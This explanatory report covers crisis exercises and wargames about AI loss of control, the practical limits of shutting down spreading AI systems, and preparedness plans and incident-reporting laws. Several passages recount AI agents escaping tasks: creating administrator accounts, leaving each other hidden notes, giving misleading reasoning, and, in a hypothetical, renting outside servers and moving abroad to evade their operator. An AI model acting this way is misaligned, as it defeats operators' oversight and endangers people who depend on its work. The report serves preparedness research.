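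A case at NASA fits this finding. In 2005 the director of its Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership proposed three futures, including one in which the center would connect NASA with private and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, in which NASA continued to dominate human spaceflight. Many of them thought private crewed flights were unrealistic. In 2020 SpaceX flew NASA's astronauts to the space station. By then the center had adopted much of the idea its leaders had rejected, and the insider who studied the case gives the scenarios some credit for the change.

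The largest randomised test measured forecasts rather than plans. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions and asked them to forecast events, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. Some received about 45 minutes of scenario training, some the same amount of probability training, and some neither. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

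Scenario training improved forecasts a little. Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week had an average error score of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year, probability training did reliably better than scenario training, perhaps partly because it taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before.

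Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the result softens his earlier one. The scenario training in the tournament warned people against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. People can apparently imagine more futures without losing accuracy if someone warns them about the arithmetic. Still, a company that wants better probabilities would gain more from spending the 45 minutes on probability training.

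### Exercises that came before a real crisis

Governments usually rehearse one disaster at a time, and on three occasions they rehearsed something close to what then happened.

In July 2004 officials from about 50 organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, responding to a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles an hour and pushed water over the levees into New Orleans. The exercise, run by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), predicted that more than a million people would leave and more than 60,000 would die. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

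The Pam scenario matched Katrina in the flood, the stranded residents and the need to rescue them by boat and take them away by bus. It overestimated the number of deaths, which was well under 2,000 in Katrina, mainly because most people with cars left in time. The scenario also had water flowing over the levees, while in Katrina many of the floodwalls broke.

Louisiana's health officials used arrangements from the exercise to treat evacuated patients, but the follow-up planning ran short of money, and the catastrophe plan was still a draft when Katrina struck. Officials knew they would need many buses, yet thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention center. The exercise had also focused on what to do after the storm, so it did little for people who had no way to leave before it.

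In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain. In the scenario, half the population fell ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 died. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and raised doubts about whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients in large numbers. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a Covid-19 test.

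This warning was specific and reached the officials responsible. The government kept the report private until after the pandemic had begun, so few outsiders could press for action. Officials had finished work on only 8 of the report's 22 lessons when Covid-19 arrived, and had paused some of the rest to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some of the work did help, since ministers based their emergency legislation in 2020 partly on a bill drafted after Cygnus.

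The public inquiry into Covid-19 found in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza and gave little thought to stopping a virus from spreading. Officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016, in a smaller exercise called Alice, but they still planned mainly for influenza.

Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises run by the US health department from January to August 2019, simulated an outbreak of a new influenza that tourists brought from China to Chicago. The scenario ended with 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states couldn't get the equipment they asked for, and the country could not make enough masks, medicines and ventilators. The same problems arose in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had killed more than a million Americans by the end of 2022.

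The health department finished its draft report in October 2019, a few months before the virus reached the United States. That was too little time to build mask factories but enough to decide who would lead the response. Instead, leadership passed from the department to FEMA in March 2020, in the middle of the crisis.

These three exercises look impressive partly because people picked them out afterwards, as they do with documents that seem to have predicted a disaster. They are better evidence of what happens to lessons after an exercise. In each, participants found real weaknesses, and the repairs then had to compete with other work for money and attention.

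### Wargames as evidence

In a wargame, players on opposing sides respond to each other's moves while referees decide the results. Analysts sometimes use these games to test a hypothesis, such as that a new weapon makes escalation more likely. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, argue that most games used this way can't support such conclusions. They say most of those they have reviewed lack sufficient controls, and that the analysts have not properly measured how far chance could explain the results. Players' backgrounds and moods vary from game to game, as do the referees, and games push players towards action in a way that real crises don't.

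The number of runs alone is a severe limit. Suppose a ministry plays a crisis three times and it never ends in war. By the same calculation that applies to clean safety tests, the highest rate of war this result does not rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three peaceful games are therefore compatible with a crisis that leads to war more often than not.

League and Dawson's own games show how much the results depend on the designer. They had AI models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. In another researcher's earlier simulated crises, 95% included tactical nuclear use. The difference might come from the goals, or from players writing their own moves in one set of games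 and choosing from a menu in the other. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell.

AI players make it easy to run a game hundreds of times, but repetition does not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

The tendency to act is a particular problem for anyone using a game to find out how officials would behave. People who give up a day for a crisis exercise expect to do something, and ordering a shutdown in a game has no real consequences. In a real crisis, the same officials might hesitate for a week if the evidence were disputed and a shutdown would cost a company a lot of money.

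A single game can still show that a problem exists. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise showed in one run that the air force had no quick way to ask the president for permission to shoot. A player who needs a telephone number that nobody has, or an authority that no law grants, has found a gap even if the scenario was unlikely. A few games can't show how often that gap would matter in real crises.

### What the method is good for

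The most recent overview comes from advocates of the method. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, introduce a special issue of *California Management Review* and write of the method's "proven advantages". That claim is too strong, given the experiments that two of the six authors, Phadnis and Schoemaker, ran. None of the issue's four articles is a controlled test, and the authors acknowledge in the introduction that the quality of scenarios varies widely and that there are no standard, objective criteria for judging it.

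One of the four articles examined the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated scenarios as a formality. Most said little about how they had built their scenarios or how these had affected their strategy, and only some reported changing an investment or business model. A regulator that required scenarios from AI developers would probably get similar documents unless it also asked which decisions had changed as a result.

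Scenarios are a poor way to estimate how likely a danger is. The experiments suggest that planners should write down their probabilities before anyone presents a scenario, base them on how often similar events have happened, and check afterwards that they still add up to 100%. If a probability has risen during the workshop, someone should be able to name a fact that justifies the increase.

Scenario planning is better suited to checking whether a plan depends on one particular future. By the conjunction rule, a need shared by several scenarios is at least as likely to arise as any one of them. Suppose an operator writes three scenarios about its AI agents, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, and at most one can happen. In all three, staff would have to cut the agents off from the network. A defence that works in only one scenario has at most a 3% chance of being useful. A tested way to disconnect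 the agents has at least a 6% chance, because it would also help in scenarios nobody has written. The operator can therefore get something useful from its scenarios even if every detail is wrong, provided it looks for the measures they have in common.

Whether anyone takes those measures depends on the follow-up after the workshop. Each weakness needs an owner, a deadline and a budget. The organisers can also schedule a second exercise to test the repairs; in Louisiana, that exercise would have cost far less than the storm did.

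## What have exercises about AI loss of control found?

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision makers in an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. The research institute RAND runs a large series of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. The series and its reports are both titled Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. In about a year, his team ran nine scenarios 52 times for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game.

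### A cyberattack with no known attacker

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players, a different group each time, acted as the US president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the meeting, and an expert briefed the players on events. RAND set the game 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. The crisis had two turns:

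1. A huge cyberattack has hit US machines that software controls, including driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have struck other countries. Nobody knows who did it.
2. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

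In each turn, the players had to advise the president. Their advice in the first turn depended mainly on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and respond forcefully enough to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
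| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |
| Unknown | Strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker may have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles |

Players asked for faster ways to trace an attack, which is unsurprising because the designers had deliberately hidden the attacker's identity. The more useful point is that the responses to different attackers exclude one another. The United States can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. Suppose the advisers put the chance that China did it at 60%, a rogue AI at 30% and terrorists at 10%. If they act on the most likely answer, there is a 40% chance that they will confront a country whose help they need. Players also said that uncertainty about further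 attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, and that pressure would be strongest when they knew least about the attacker.

The measures in the last row of the table are therefore the most practical result. Players called them "no-regret" options because they would help no matter who was responsible.

### What the players lacked

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how disconnecting it would affect the people who relied on it. Lacking a better guide, they started from the government's general list of critical sectors. Some wanted manufacturers to build a physical off switch into each machine, but players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. Attackers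 would also have reason to target a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city.

Players were right to doubt that the government could shut things down quickly. A year after RAND published the report, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. Officials might also have trouble finding the machines, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

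In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and could destroy much of what the players were trying to protect. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks, leaving the government without a reliable way to coordinate. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand. Two groups discussed the public's role. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

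Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. Most of what they asked for, including backups for finance, food and health care, would therefore have to be in place before the crisis.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only one official among its twelve players. The games are therefore poor evidence of what a real government would decide. There were also only four runs, so an issue that came up in all of them could still be absent from about half of such games (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). The findings about missing powers and lists are better supported, because anyone can check outside the game whether these exist, as Colgan and colleagues did for electricity.

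### When is it a crisis, and who can judge the danger?

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded and promoted its developer. In the second, a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so the government no longer had a single company to pressure.

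This scenario is about misuse, since the model does what the criminals want. But officials would face many of the same questions if a model acted without instructions, including whether the situation is a crisis at all. The officials in the exercise had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. RAND published this finding on 1 July 2026, four days after OpenAI's on-call staff traced a port sweep to the company's own agents and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's later rule for pausing after severe alerts is the kind of threshold the officials lacked.

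The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves. They relied on the risk assessments that its developer chose to share, which might be biased. The government in the scenario also had reason to hesitate, because acting against the developer would mean admitting that it had backed a dangerous product.

Other RAND games also raised the problem of verification. In Two Moonshots, a scenario Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have already built AGI and asks Washington for support. Girven reports that the need for credible technical verification was a common theme across six runs. This makes sense, since the players had to decide how far to support a company whose main claim they couldn't check. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic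 disruption recommends that governments learn to evaluate leading models independently of what their developers report.

In seven games about what RAND calls societal warfare, China exploited Americans' anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on those games, players also struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond.

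This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND wrote the scenarios, led the discussions and chose which remarks to record. Any assumptions its staff share would therefore affect all the games.

Adding up the games in different reports may also exaggerate the evidence, because some games may count in more than one report. RAND's report on loss of control combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios, which were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, in Europe and in Korea. The report collects what players thought they would need in a period when technical control, the economy and public trust in institutions might all collapse. The report on economic disruption also covers 26 games, and one of its two scenarios is again Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 17 European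 games played between October 2025 and February 2026.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. It starts years before the kind of crisis that opens RAND's scenarios, when companies and countries are competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

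The game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or spying on a rival, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has a budget and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength, which affect whether its actions succeed. The most advanced technology available is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

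Across the games, company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Governments reacted slowly, and usually only after something had gone wrong. Teams often split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc that reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. The side that was behind often used military force to keep the other from deploying it. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. Cooperation was hard, and usually happened only when governments took over companies or formed partnerships with them.

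These patterns matter for control because a company in a race has less time to test its systems and less reason to stop one that is behaving oddly. The facilitators say running the games made them much more worried about a race, and especially about a war that fear of AI might start.

The paper also acknowledges limits to what the game can show. The three people who facilitated the games also helped design the game and write the paper, so they may have steered the stories towards outcomes they expected. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory. Most players already knew a good deal about AI risk. In 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism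 movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

The most important limitation for this subject is that the facilitator decided how safe an advanced system was when a team built one, and the three facilitators did this differently. The number of times an AI escaped in these games would therefore reflect the facilitators' judgement and could not be used to estimate how often it would happen in reality. Governments may also have been slow partly because the rules let a state act on only two problems each turn, even if it had a dozen urgent ones. The companies' habit of promising safety and then neglecting it is harder to attribute to the game's design, since the players chose it themselves.

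Gruetzemacher, one of the three facilitators, has since worked on loss-of-control scenarios. His 2026 paper on incident management sorts them by how hard recovery would be and whether the system is working against people. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that cut the power when a wire overheats. If the system is resisting, he recommends measures that become steadily stronger. Where recovery would be impossible, he argues for investing now to limit what an AI could attack. To use this scheme, officials must first work out which kind of incident they face. RAND's players asked for a way to make one such distinction, between an accident and a deliberate attack.

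### The companies' own exercises

Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe. According to a summary of the report in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months. They were also hurrying to brief members of Congress. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) concludes that the companies are evidently preparing for a massive political revolt against their products. OpenAI says that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

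The companies' timing is close to that in a public warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a month earlier. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), he said in September that AI agents working together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within 6 to 12 months if developers did not put more time into safeguards. If October 2027 passes without a major attack of this kind, the companies will have been wrong about the date.

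Lawson thinks the exercises repeat a script that has failed in American cybersecurity policy for thirty years. In the script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and the government will act only after the disaster unless the scenario frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence because serious people are worried.

He is right that a scenario isn't evidence that the event will happen, and experiments on scenario planning suggest that people who rehearse a scenario in detail may come to think it more likely than they should. But by October there was also evidence from real incidents, because agents had broken into several organisations that year. Those incidents did far less harm than a city losing its water would, so the companies still need to explain why the next one would be so much worse.

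A rehearsal can be useful even if its forecast for 2027 is wrong. For example, a company might discover that nobody on the night shift can reach the person allowed to shut down a model, and fix that. But outsiders can press for such fixes only if they know what the company found, which was also a problem with the private report on Exercise Cygnus.

### Invented crises and real ones

RAND's players faced a far more dramatic emergency than anything that happened in 2026:

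| | Robot Insurgency | Incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths in one city and attacks worldwide | Stolen data, deleted records and compromised servers, with no reported deaths |
| What the agents wanted | Unknown | Mostly to pass a test or finish a task |
| Who first had to respond | The president's advisers | On-call staff, security teams and a volunteer software maintainer |
| How they found out | Visible destruction | Alerts, crashes, or a search of old records months later |
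| Time until they knew who was responsible | One week | One week for the Hugging Face attack, about seven months for Anthropic's January incident |

The exercise's designers were about right about how quickly attribution would happen, although the question in July was slightly different. Hugging Face recognised within days that AI agents were responsible, while the players took a week. However, it was OpenAI, the operator, that confirmed whose agents they were.

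The problem the exercises anticipated best was dependence on the developer for information. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of what the public knows about their incidents, and the companies decided which outsiders could examine the records and on what terms. Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation in September, so a government that had relied on it would have been misinformed even though nobody had lied.

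The players' wish for a list of what to shut down also turned out to reflect a real problem. In July, OpenAI overlooked a version of its own model on its own machines for several days, and a government would find it much harder to locate every affected robot and data centre in a country.

The agents in Robot Insurgency produce no messages, though the players wanted to study their psychology. In the events of 2026, the agents wrote far more than outside investigators could read, and Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading. A more realistic exercise would give players a thousand long transcripts, a few hours to interpret them, and a developer's summary that might be wrong.

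The largest gap is that the games start too late. The president's advisers get involved only when a disaster is big enough to reach them, and no disaster in 2026 was. The decisions that mattered in the July attack came earlier, when OpenAI's staff found a message board in May, let a test continue on 27 June, and restarted it on 7 July. At the end of some of its games, RAND asks players what would have prevented the crisis. This helps, but the players are still high officials thinking about national policy, so none of them has to decide whether an odd alert justifies stopping an expensive test.

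RAND's choice of a larger disaster is reasonable because its games are meant for governments, and small incidents may precede large ones. But an AI company could write a useful exercise from its own records. The players would be on-call engineers, and in the first turn they would receive a report that agents in a hacking test had begun sweeping the network. In the second turn, they could learn that another team had seen the agents leaving one another notes in May. The organiser would record whether anyone stopped the test in the first turn and whether anyone thought to ask other teams what they knew.

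### Whether playing makes anyone better prepared

RAND and the Intelligence Rising team have good evidence that players raise sensible concerns, but evidence that playing improves what people do in a real crisis is much harder to find. Smith and colleagues report what players discussed and asked for, but didn't test whether the players made better decisions afterwards. The Intelligence Rising team left its evaluation of the game's effect on players for a later paper. Girven writes that the games reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but you can't judge this from notes of a discussion without a way to score the decisions.

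RAND could test fairly cheaply whether its games prepare officials for a loss of control. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, it has run hundreds of simulations. Even 200 games with 13 players each would have filled 2,600 places, more than enough for a randomised test. RAND could invite officials as usual, then choose at random which half plays now and which half plays three months later. In between, both halves would receive the same unannounced drill, such as a call from a company that has lost track of an agent in a power utility's network. The researchers would measure how long each official took to reach someone with the authority to disconnect it. If those who had already played were no quicker, the games would still be of some use for finding gaps, but RAND would have less reason to describe them as preparation.

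## What must be ready before control is lost?

A drill that times how quickly an official can find someone to disconnect an agent assumes that disconnecting it will work. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, as Vox points out, so there is no single computer to unplug. People tend to expect disconnection to work because every computer has a plug.

### Switching a system off

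To shut down an AI system, people have to find every running copy, have the authority to stop each one, and manage without the system afterwards.

In July 2026 OpenAI struggled to find every copy of its own research model, even though the model ran on the company's own machines. On 20 July responders blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym, the hacking test. They also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it, but it overlooked one version until 29 July.

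Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left where anyone could read them, and used these to make themselves administrators of the software server. Stopping only the earlier agents would have left this route open.

The overlooked version did no harm that OpenAI reported, but one missed copy could matter a great deal if a system could copy itself. Suppose 500 copies are running and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding them all is

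0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. If the copies could double their number every hour, a single survivor would become 512 in nine hours. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a good inventory finds every copy in a data centre at once and a bad one misses them all. An operator therefore gains more from keeping a complete inventory than from planning a thorough search.

A developer may lack the authority to shut down a copy of its AI system that runs on someone else's machines. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, says nobody could unplug an AI system that rented computing power from a cloud company. In fact the cloud company still could, but someone would have to tell it which customer was the AI system,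 and it would have to believe them. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies at all. Governments may not be able to help quickly either, since US authorities have no fast and lawful way to cut an escaped system's electricity.

The operator also has to be able to do without the system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the July breach forced the company to pause its own model training. That was expensive, but nobody's medicine depended on it. In general, an operator who isn't sure whether an alert is real should stop the system if

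chance that the alert is real > cost of stopping ÷ harm avoided by stopping

Suppose a hospital group uses agents to order medicines and receives an alert about them. Stopping the agents for a day costs $2 million and would avoid $50 million of harm if the alert is real, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance that it is real is above 4%. If staff have kept up a way to order by telephone, and stopping therefore costs only $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The group could then justify stopping on much weaker evidence.

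Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about governments. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the country can get through it, so he recommends investing now in supplies of food, medicine and power. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a commercial reason. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, for much the same reasons that Perrow expected accidents in other complex systems. Firms and countries that can absorb these accidents with little loss might then overtake those that adopted AI first, because what counts is the benefit left after accident losses. Jackson's scenarios are invented, so they show only that this could happen. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

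### Stopping an AI that has spread across the internet

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a far worse case, in which an AI that threatens humanity has spread around the world. He looked for measures with worldwide effect that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in wires and antennas below. At the strongest expected field, 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy the small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly protected. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres.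 The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The pulses might do more damage to the power grids that people need than to the AI, and other nuclear powers would probably mistake the launches for an attack and respond with their own weapons.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but its engineers built it to survive failures. The US government could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes to their networks, though most of those companies are probably based abroad. It could also disable the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numeric addresses. This option is more feasible because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's 13 root servers are American. But many other servers keep copies of the records,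 so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numeric addresses directly.

Cutting physical connections would be slower and harder. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points (where networks meet) and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,500 exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites. All these measures would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

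Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though they don't exist yet. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto infected computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to beat it, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could break into.

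Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and it involved no experiments. He also considered only measures with worldwide reach, which left out some of the most practical ones, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or isolating part of a network. His paper therefore doesn't show that a spreading AI would be unstoppable, but it makes a good case that a government without prior arrangements with other countries and companies would have only bad options. Vermeer recommends making such arrangements in advance and putting most effort into prevention.

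### What the published plans recommend

Four published plans cover preparation in more detail, and each concentrates on a different stage.

Stix and colleagues focus on conditions that an operator can already check before anything goes wrong, because they think nobody yet understands well enough which abilities or tendencies lead a model to escape control. These conditions are the system's deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world, such as a browser or a bank account), and its permissions (what it may do with those resources). For example, an agent that files expenses might need access to a bank account but only permission to read from it. They also argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because a well-meaning system can still malfunction.

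*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) starts from China's existing emergency system. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI services and define four levels of severity.

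Zhang and colleagues want to strengthen the first two phases with frontier safety policies, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would count as a warning, and which safeguards it will then add. They say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them.

Somani and colleagues cover the moment when someone has to decide whether an incident is serious, and Gruetzemacher mainly covers what happens next. His containment measures target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that he says an AI needs to keep running.

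| Plan | Before an incident | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Agree on a definition and on signs to look for; hold drills; protect whistleblowers | Follow a written procedure for raising the alarm; contain the system quickly and flexibly | Not among the main recommendations |
| Stix and colleagues | Remove tools and permissions the task doesn't need; look for failures that could spread between systems | Rely on close monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to start | Not part of the framework |
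| Gruetzemacher | Install automatic circuit breakers; make a shutdown easier to survive | Cut off data centres, networks or power, in proportion to the danger | Eliminate the threat before lifting the restrictions, then restore services |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publish warning thresholds and the safeguards that go with them; test models at set intervals | Use China's existing response system | Use China's existing recovery system |

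### From the first alert to an emergency

The following hypothetical incident involves all four plans. A firm runs 2,000 agents that buy medicines for 400 hospitals, with instructions to prevent shortages. Faster orders are more likely to succeed, so the agents have rented servers from a cloud company and started more agents there without anyone at the firm knowing.

The firm could have prevented it. Under the approach Stix and colleagues recommend, it would have classed the work as high-stakes, noticed that agents with a purchasing account could rent servers, and blocked payments to any company that doesn't sell medicines. It would also have tested how its agents behave when rival firms' agents want the same drugs. The policies Zhang and colleagues propose apply instead to the developer of the underlying model. The developer might have found in testing that the model could set up agents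 on outside servers, but that would have helped only if it had warned its customers.

On Monday morning an accountant notices an invoice from a cloud company the firm has never used. Somani and colleagues' advice matters most at this point, because the accountant needs to know whom to tell and the engineers need a rule about when to stop the agents. Without a procedure, the invoice might sit in a queue until the end of the month. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US government hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. Its scenario includes company employees who are worried about a new system but don't know whom to contact.

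By noon the engineers have stopped the 2,000 agents on the firm's own machines, but orders keep arriving. The cloud company suspends the account that evening. By then some of the agents have moved to two other providers abroad.

On Tuesday rival firms' agents react to the rush by ordering more, and several hospitals run short of antibiotics. Gruetzemacher treats accidental and adversarial losses of control differently, and this one has features of both. The rush is accidental, and a circuit breaker that capped each buyer's daily orders would end it. The agents that keep moving are harder to classify, because they may only be trying to prevent shortages but in practice are evading their operator. Gruetzemacher's scheme for stopping them is to isolate particular machines first and make wider network cuts if that fails. The government could cap orders and act against the moving agents at the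 same time, but only if someone had already built the cap and the foreign providers knew which officials to believe.

On Wednesday the health ministry declares an emergency, suspends automated medicine orders and tells hospitals to use the telephone. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency" for catastrophes with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and Gruetzemacher's definition of losing control is about as strict. A ministry that waited to meet either definition would respond too late. Four levels of severity, as in the Chinese guidelines, would let it start responding on Monday without declaring a catastrophe.

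By Friday the shortages have eased and hospitals want their automatic ordering back. Gruetzemacher warns that the danger returns if officials lift the restrictions before removing the threat. He is referring to dormant copies that an adversarial system has hidden on other devices. In this case, investigators would also have to cancel the logins and payment accounts that the agents had collected, which could take longer than stopping the agents did.

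### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now make the largest developers plan for a loss of control and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories must adopt a safety framework before putting a model on the market, with several tiers of risk, including at least one that current models have not reached. They must also estimate when their models might go beyond the highest tier. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which makes prompt reports more likely.

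California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

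These duties fit the July attack on Hugging Face poorly. Under SB 53 as California enacted it, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack meets those conditions.

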